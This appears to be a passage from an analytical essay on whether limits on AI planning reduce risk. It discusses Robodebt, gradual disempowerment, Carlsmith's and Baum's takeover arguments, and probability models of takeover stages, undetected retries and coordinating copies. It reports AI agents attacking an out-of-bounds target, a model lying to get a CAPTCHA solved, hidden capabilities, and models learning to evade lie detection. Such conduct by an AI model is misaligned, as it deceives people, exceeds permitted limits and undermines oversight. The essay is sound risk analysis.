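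As with accidents by agents, the damage from automated decisions grows with the number of decisions, the error rate, the harm each mistake does and the time until someone stops the system. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% wrong makes 100 mistakes a day, or 36,500 if a year passes before anyone corrects it. Planning competence affects this total only where a decision requires planning, and many official decisions don't. A language model could make far more of these decisions than a formula can, because it can read letters and medical reports, and it wouldn't have to plan as long as each case is separate.

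Robodebt also gives reason to doubt that organisations will withhold authority from a system that performs badly. Its errors were a public scandal by early 2017, but the government kept using the averaging method until late 2019.

### Harms that accumulate

These harms are large, but none of them threatens humanity as a whole. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that enough smaller harms together might. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. On what she calls the decisive view, such a catastrophe is one overwhelming event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. She cites Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a set of events that are bad in total. On the accumulative view, harms that people usually discuss as ethical or social problems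 build up until they pass a critical threshold.

Her argument begins with familiar effects of AI, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Each weakens institutions that help a society absorb shocks. The effects also reinforce one another. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to organise in an emergency. Eventually a shock that the society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

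A toy calculation shows how small losses of resilience could matter. Suppose larger shocks are exponentially rarer, so the yearly chance of one big enough to cause collapse is e^(−R), where R is resilience. If R is 7, the chance is about 0.09% a year, or 9% over a century. If R falls by a third, the chance rises to about 0.9% a year, or 61% over a century. The numbers are invented, and with a different distribution of shocks the increase could be much smaller.

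The argument also depends on damage building up faster than people repair it. Australia's courts ordered or approved large repayments of Robodebt money, and most of the persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wore off within a year. Other damage lasts, as when strangers have already copied pictures. Kasirzadeh's account is a reason to ask whether lasting damage is growing, which nobody seems to have measured.

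*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow path to catastrophe that doesn't need a final shock. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well. People partly ensure this on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also have to take account of people because companies can't run without workers and customers, and governments can't run without taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

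As AI takes over work that institutions relied on people to do, those institutions need people less, and people lose much of the leverage that came from being needed. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back. Losses in one area spread to others, for instance when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the law. People may eventually be unable to regain their influence, or even to meet their basic needs, although no AI system planned this outcome.

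Similar worries are older than the paper. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in 2019 predicted a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning made societies better at pursuing whatever they can measure. They also cite the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who described "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems" under competitive pressure. (Christiano had a second worry, about patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence inside AI systems and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. That one comes closer to takeover by a system that plans.)

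The removal test gives a mixed result for gradual disempowerment. No AI system has to plan the outcome. But the argument depends on AI that can replace people in most of their work, and much of that work involves planning. For example, a construction company still needs a site manager if its software can't work out the order of jobs on a site. If AI couldn't plan at all, it would stop replacing people early on, and they would keep most of their leverage.

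A lasting limit that kept AI from replacing nearly all human work would slow the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, perhaps by a lot. If AI could do only 60% of the tasks in an economy, companies and governments would still depend on people for the rest. The people who could do the remaining 40% might be able to demand more for it, but that wouldn't help those who could do only the automated part. Because Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion requires nearly complete replacement, such a limit would affect it much more than it would affect harms like those from Grok or Robodebt.

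*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' account requires that assumption, but Kasirzadeh's depends on it less, because manipulation, surveillance and insecure software don't require machines that can do everyone's job. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people could still use existing systems in all of those ways, though it is very doubtful that this would be enough to bring down a society.

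### Whether these harms belong to the institutions

Most of the harms described here can be traced to identifiable people. Ministers and officials chose to run Robodebt, and Knight's managers had no procedure for checking a technician's work. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three members for most of 2025, and writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". OpenAI and SpaceX point to their users. On this view, institutions and individuals are responsible for the harms, and counting them as dangers of AI confuses a tool with the people who misuse it.

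People are mostly to blame for the harm Robodebt caused. A program that divides annual income by 26 can't be negligent, and the Royal Commission directed its criticism at people. Whether automation raised the risk is a separate question, which can be answered by comparing the same institution with and without it. Before Robodebt, Australia's welfare department already averaged incomes to find overpayments, but staff looked into each case. Australian newspapers reported in early 2017 that the number of debt notices had risen from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. As far as anyone knows, the officials were no more careless than before, but automation let their mistake reach about 50 times as many people.

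The cause is harder to isolate in the Grok case. The number of images rose fourteenfold within days, while the company and its users stayed largely the same. But the editing feature had been available only since 29 December, and Musk publicised it two days later by posting a picture of himself in a bikini. Although the publicity depended on the tool, nobody can say how much of the rise came from each.

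A family with a false debt or a faked picture is harmed whether or not the software had a plan. Premise 2 would be true by definition if an AI system "does" harm only when it carries out a plan of its own, but the argument could not then support the critics' reassurance about safety, which depends on how many people get hurt.

The objection is weakest against gradual disempowerment. Holding institutions responsible helps somewhat as long as people can vote out a government, sue a company or refuse to work for it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that those powers will weaken as institutions need people less.

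## Loss of control, where planning is part of the argument

The Australian government ended Robodebt without any resistance from the software. Loss of control is the fear that a system would resist being stopped. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out a detailed version of the argument. Carlsmith points out that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a system that sought power would work against the people who tried to stop it. He accepts that AI systems that don't seek power may do a lot of harm, but finds it much harder to see why people would fail to correct them before the harm threatened everyone. In this argument, then, a system needs planning to overcome opposition, which Grok and Robodebt never had to do.

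### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith argues that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
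4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each of the six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six premises are true. He estimated this probability at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later.

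Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system that only writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. Strategic awareness means that the system's model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people switching it off, and would use the prediction in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board.

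These definitions set no standard of reliability, and they allow several parts to do the planning together. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, another that predicts whether human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and another that divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combination pursues the company's profits, though no single part does. Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo framework, in which a model proposes plans and other software checks them, has a similar structure. Premise 1 could therefore hold even if language models were limited in what they could plan alone, provided somebody built the right system around one.

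A ceiling on the whole system would do the most damage to premise 1. Carlsmith gave that premise about 65%, so his other five must together come to roughly 7.7% to produce the overall 5%. Someone who cut premise 1 to 10% and agreed with him about the rest would get 0.8%. (He thinks that going below 10% would be "weirdly confident".)

A limit on planning ability would also make premise 5 much weaker, because people would resist and the systems would have to keep outmanoeuvring them. It would weaken premise 4 less, since that premise concerns the total damage from all such systems. Premise 2 depends on how useful planners are, and an unreliable planner is less useful, although people already use unreliable agents. Premise 3 would hardly change. A poor planner would be worse at hiding a bad objective during testing, but the limit wouldn't improve the objective. Premise 6 is about whether the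 outcome would be bad, so the limit doesn't affect it.

### Doubts about whether AI systems would seek power

Many of the philosophical objections are about whether a capable planner would seek power, rather than whether AI systems can plan. They bear on premises 3 and 4, which both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek money and computing power and try to stay switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

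Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the objections. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argues that AI systems may avoid improving themselves because they couldn't control the goals of their improved successors. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel says the important question is whether power would help real systems achieve the goals they end up with, which their training will constrain. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues answer that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. They regard the dispute as unsettled, including whether advanced systems need to have goals at all.

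*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports the conclusion about catastrophe, and the evidence for the first doesn't establish the third. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

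He also doubts that highly capable systems would pursue badly worded goals so literally. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence about what an agent will do. For example, agents in the Hugging Face intrusion attacked the company even though they had written that it was out of bounds.

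Thorstad's distinction is the more important of his two points, and it gives a reason for doubt that would hold even if planning had no limits. The two kinds of doubt apply to different premises, so their effects multiply. Someone who halves the probability of premise 1 because of a limit on planning, and halves the probability of premise 4 because of Thorstad's distinction, ends up with a quarter of Carlsmith's figure.

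### Baum's seven characteristics

Carlsmith was writing about future systems. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, asked how close existing models had come. He took seven characteristics from earlier writing on takeover and compared them with the published evidence about language models. His simplified formula is

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

where R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the first six characteristics make the system able to take over, and P_K is the probability that it then does so with catastrophic results, which depends on whether it has dangerous goals.

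| Characteristic | Meaning | Baum's finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own abilities, for example with more computing power | Far short of what takeover may need |
| C2. Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition | Poor even at basic tasks |
| C3. Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, with doubts |
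| C4. Hacking | Exploiting security flaws for its own goals | A tool for human operators |
| C5. Technology research | Developing new technologies by itself | A tool for human scientists |
| C6. Economic productivity | Earning income or replacing workers | Substantial promise, with doubts |
| C7. Dangerous goals | Aims that would lead to a catastrophic takeover | Unclear |

Baum concluded that the probability that current models could take over was low, perhaps very low. He kept it above zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires, and a model might conceal what it can do. He called strategizing arguably the most important of the relevant capabilities. His evidence on it included Kambhampati's work and a test in which GPT-4 had to write sentences that still made sense with their words in reverse order. GPT-4 offered "We need both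 to survive", which reverses to the ungrammatical "Survive to both need we".

That evidence is now out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro has matched a competition-winning planner on new problems, and several models have completed a 32-step simulated attack. But Baum's definition of strategizing includes intelligent opposition, which neither test involved. The closest public example is the AISI run with the invented identities, in which the agent adapted to its opponent but still failed.

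Hacking has changed more than any other item on the list. Baum saw a gap between models that help human hackers and models that carry out attacks on their own initiative. The Hugging Face agents closed at least part of that gap by choosing a target nobody had given them and exploiting previously unknown flaws to reach it. However, they were still pursuing an assigned task, and GPT-6 Astra, tested later, failed against fully hardened targets.

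Baum's evidence on social manipulation was mostly games and anecdotes, such as the report that a model claimed to have poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Models have since out-persuaded champion debaters in controlled experiments. But most of the effect faded within a year, and changing a stranger's opinion of a policy falls far short of getting an official to hand over a password.

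Evidence that models can do technology research and economically productive work has improved less than benchmark scores suggest. Claude Mythos Preview beat most of the specialists who took the same biological design exercise, but outside experts still find the newest Claude models weak at producing new ideas. Ramez Naam's figures suggest that in ordinary company work, models are dependable only on tasks that take about 15 minutes or less. A system that could phase people out of the economy would have to do far better. Intelligence amplification depends largely on how much AI research the models can do.

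Dangerous goals remain the least understood item. Anthropic saw no sign in its three break-ins that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. Many of the Hugging Face agents helped one another in ways nobody had assigned, but nothing they did suggests an aim that would require taking over the world.

As of late 2026, a takeover by today's models still looks very unlikely, mainly because they don't plan dependably when competent people are working against them. In 2024, it was fair to say the main reason was that models couldn't plan.

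### Ten stages and what happens after a failure

Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has ten necessary stages, such as copying the system out of its developer's control, getting money and keeping people from noticing. If the system succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, it gets through all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per stage the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. An 80% success rate would therefore make a takeover unlikely, even though it would be high enough to make fraud very profitable.

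This assumes that one failure ends the attempt, but if people don't notice the failure, the system can try the stage again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try has probability d of ending the whole attempt. The system then gets through each stage with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). Its probability of getting through all ten stages is that value raised to the tenth power.

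| Chance that a failed try ends the attempt | All ten stages, 80% success per try | All ten stages, 50% success per try |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 39% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A system with even odds at each try succeeds overall 39% of the time if each failure has a 10% chance of making people stop it. A much more reliable system succeeds only 31% of the time if that chance is 50%. The numbers are invented, and real stages wouldn't be independent or equally hard, but the comparison shows that a limit on reliability protects people from takeover only as far as they notice failures and act on them.

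Clumsy attempts to take control also alert people to the risk, and Carlsmith calls them warning shots. A weak planner is more likely to misjudge its chances and get caught, while a better one would avoid attempts it expected to fail. If AI planning ability stayed limited, these warnings would therefore continue, a benefit that people who dismiss the risk rarely mention.

Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough. Developers might correct the behaviour without changing the objective. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Some developers would also continue despite the warnings because of competition. He compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions are still a problem. OpenAI's failure to act on early warnings before the Hugging Face attack supports his view.

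### Stored plans, many copies and voluntary handover

A system that can't devise a strategy might still follow one that people have written down. People have published many accounts of coups, espionage and fraud, as well as fiction and research about AI takeover. Following written strategies works well for the parts of a takeover that people have done many times, such as breaking into a server or moving stolen money. It works less well for a whole takeover, because no AI system has ever taken power and so there is no account of how to do it. Defenders can also read the same material. Carlsmith notes that planning is especially useful in new and complicated situations with few chances for trial and error, and a takeover fits that description well. A novelty ceiling would therefore be a serious obstacle, even for a system with a perfect memory.

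Bales and colleagues describe another route to power, which they call supernumerosity. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable systems could appear quickly, and if they cooperated, their numbers might be enough to gain power. Copies do help sustain long operations. Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face kept an attack going for days by passing notes to one another.

Running more copies of a model improves reliability only if the copies fail independently. If three independent copies attempt each of ten stages, and one success is enough, an 80% success rate per stage rises to 99.2%, and the chance of completing all ten is about 92%. But when METR ran the same models repeatedly on the same tasks, the runs mostly succeeded or failed together. If the model can't do one of the ten stages, adding copies won't help.

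More copies also give defenders more chances to discover a plot. If 700 people conspired and each independently had a 1% chance of informing the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so is 99.9%. But in the evidence from Hugging Face, none of the hundreds of agents on the message board tried to alert a human. They were copies of only two models, so this is closer to one observation than to hundreds. That similarity is part of the problem, because a group of copies may lack the dissenters who expose human plots.

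People may also hand control to AI without being outwitted. Bales and colleagues give the example of armed forces letting AI control drones. In one of Baum's illustrative scenarios, which doesn't require the models to scheme, companies and governments let language models run more and more of the economy, until removing the automation would cause great suffering. Human oversight then lapses, the models behave more and more erratically, and people lose the resources they need to survive.

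Voluntary handover removes the need for deception but leaves most of the need for competence, because the AI systems must first work well for a long time, as in gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith compares the pressure to use AI with the pressure people would feel to use super-intelligent chimpanzees that could design vaccines and win wars, even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might one day turn on them. Nobody would take that risk if the vaccines usually failed. The exceptions are cases like Robodebt, where officials gave authority to software that did the job badly, but people could take that authority back.

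### Clumsy systems against careless people

Two online essays try to show that an AI could take over even under weaker assumptions about it. *Set Sail For Fail?* leaves out advanced nanotechnology, self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, which many readers find far-fetched. It assumes only fast reactions, a perfect memory of public data and "superior strategic planning", and that somebody has given the system an explicitly harmful goal and no safeguards. The argument therefore still depends on planning, the ability that the sceptic denies.

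*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* goes further by assuming less competent defenders. It argues that most published stories of takeover by artificial superintelligence (ASI) feature a brilliant AI because they assume a reasonably competent civilisation, and that the record doesn't justify this assumption. In one of its examples, a programming error at OpenAI reversed a reward signal, so training pushed a model towards the most sexually explicit text possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. The essay's imagined scenarios include governments ordering laboratories to switch off safety measures, companies rejecting safeguards that add 2% to costs, and people openly helping a visibly hostile AI because they admire it or expect to profit.

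In terms of the table, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that d is small. Some of the 2026 incidents support this, since Australia's systems never detected the intrusion into the Medicare portal. However, the AI in the essay is slightly better than humans in the relevant fields and can do original science, including work on a virus with human helpers. The "low competence" in the title refers mostly to humans, and the essay gives no case in which a system that can't plan defeats humanity.

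Small failures may also be a poor guide to how people would respond to a large one. Staff ignore alerts partly because most are false alarms, and a government that overlooks a stolen file would be unlikely to overlook thousands of deaths. One commenter on the essay pointed out that AI development depends on working chip factories and research laboratories. A bad enough disaster would interrupt them while leaving survivors, and so might stop the AI before it could kill everyone. Another commenter hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful.

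These replies make extinction by a clumsy system look much less likely than a disaster that kills many people and then ends, but they do little to rule out such a disaster. The essay's best point is that competence is relative, so a limit on AI competence would not keep people equally safe if they became more careless or connected more of the world to AI.

### Automated AI research

A limit on AI's planning ability might not last, and AI systems that do AI research could help remove it. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version of this idea, as described by Bales and colleagues, human-level AI would lead to AI that surpasses most people, which would in turn lead to AI far beyond any human. The later steps depend on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence produces a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

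If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% better than itself, the 25th successor is nearly 11 times as good as the original. If each improvement is only half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement levels off at about 21%. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic. Bales and colleagues find neither the supporters nor the critics fully convincing, and question whether it makes sense to say that one system is 10% more intelligent than another.

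The measurements are relevant to the earlier question of how much of the work AI can do. OpenAI estimates that its own agents complete just under half of research tasks of two to four hours, but this is weak evidence about projects that last months. The results were less favourable when METR tested models' judgement by having them design new evaluations.

As in a weapons project, the work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the research instantly, progress would be at most ten times as fast. A ceiling that kept models from choosing research directions or running long projects would therefore limit the acceleration, unless researchers found ways to do without those tasks.

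An AI's unreliability hinders research much less than it hinders a takeover. A failed experiment wastes computing time, but it doesn't alert an opponent as a failed step in a plot would. Researchers can often check a proposed improvement by running it, and they can divide a long project into short tasks and supply the plan themselves. An unreliable AI could therefore still speed up research, which would shorten the time between the first warning shots and much more capable systems.

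Safety research is an exception, because nobody can check it so easily. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* summarises an argument by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth that the most likely route to catastrophe is through "slop", work that looks right but isn't. Early AI systems would produce plausible but wrong solutions for controlling stronger ones, and developers would believe them and go ahead. The early systems would cause the trouble through incompetence and would need no hidden aims. The stronger systems would still have to be capable enough to take over, so this route needs planning at the end even though it starts with a failure of planning.

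### The reply that only catastrophe matters

A sceptic can accept that systems with poor planning help fraudsters, delete databases and send out false debt notices, and still say that this doesn't justify the alarm about AI. Societies live with many dangerous products, the sceptic can argue, and only catastrophe, which takes planning, would set AI apart. This position is stronger than the claim that language models are harmless, which the evidence contradicts.

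It is too strict as a standard for what deserves attention, since governments regulate cars even though no single car crash threatens civilisation. As a claim about what catastrophe requires, it is ambiguous in the same way as premise 2, because it leaves open who has to do the planning.

An intelligence agency might have a system that was superb at breaking into networks and running propaganda, while its officers chose the goals and judged when to act. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, carried out a plan its makers had devised. In such cases the people and the software together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, even if the software has only the advanced capability. He deliberately sets this possibility aside and says there are lots of other ways to worry about AI. If a small group used such a system to seize permanent control of a country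 or the world, everyone else would be as powerless as if the machine had planned it. Someone who used AI to help make and release a disease could cause mass death without wanting to rule anyone.

The sceptic can fairly reply that human planners can direct only a limited number of systems at once, that they leave traces when they coordinate, and that police and governments have long experience of stopping them. Someone planning a coup also needs soldiers and officials to obey, and an AI that did those people's jobs badly would be a poor substitute. A ceiling on AI planning competence would therefore hinder human plotters too, though less than it would hinder an AI acting alone, because the humans could correct the AI's mistakes and make the difficult decisions themselves.

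An institution can also cause a catastrophe it never planned. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. The software had no goal or strategy, but people had already written the war plans and connected the warning to them, so a single wrong output might have been enough to start a nuclear war. An AI system in the same position wouldn't need to be able to plan to cause the same harm.

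The sceptic is right that a lasting ceiling on AI planning ability would make it much less likely that AI systems could take over against people who notice and fight back. Such a ceiling would protect much less against a catastrophe in which people supply the plan or have already connected a faulty system to weapons.
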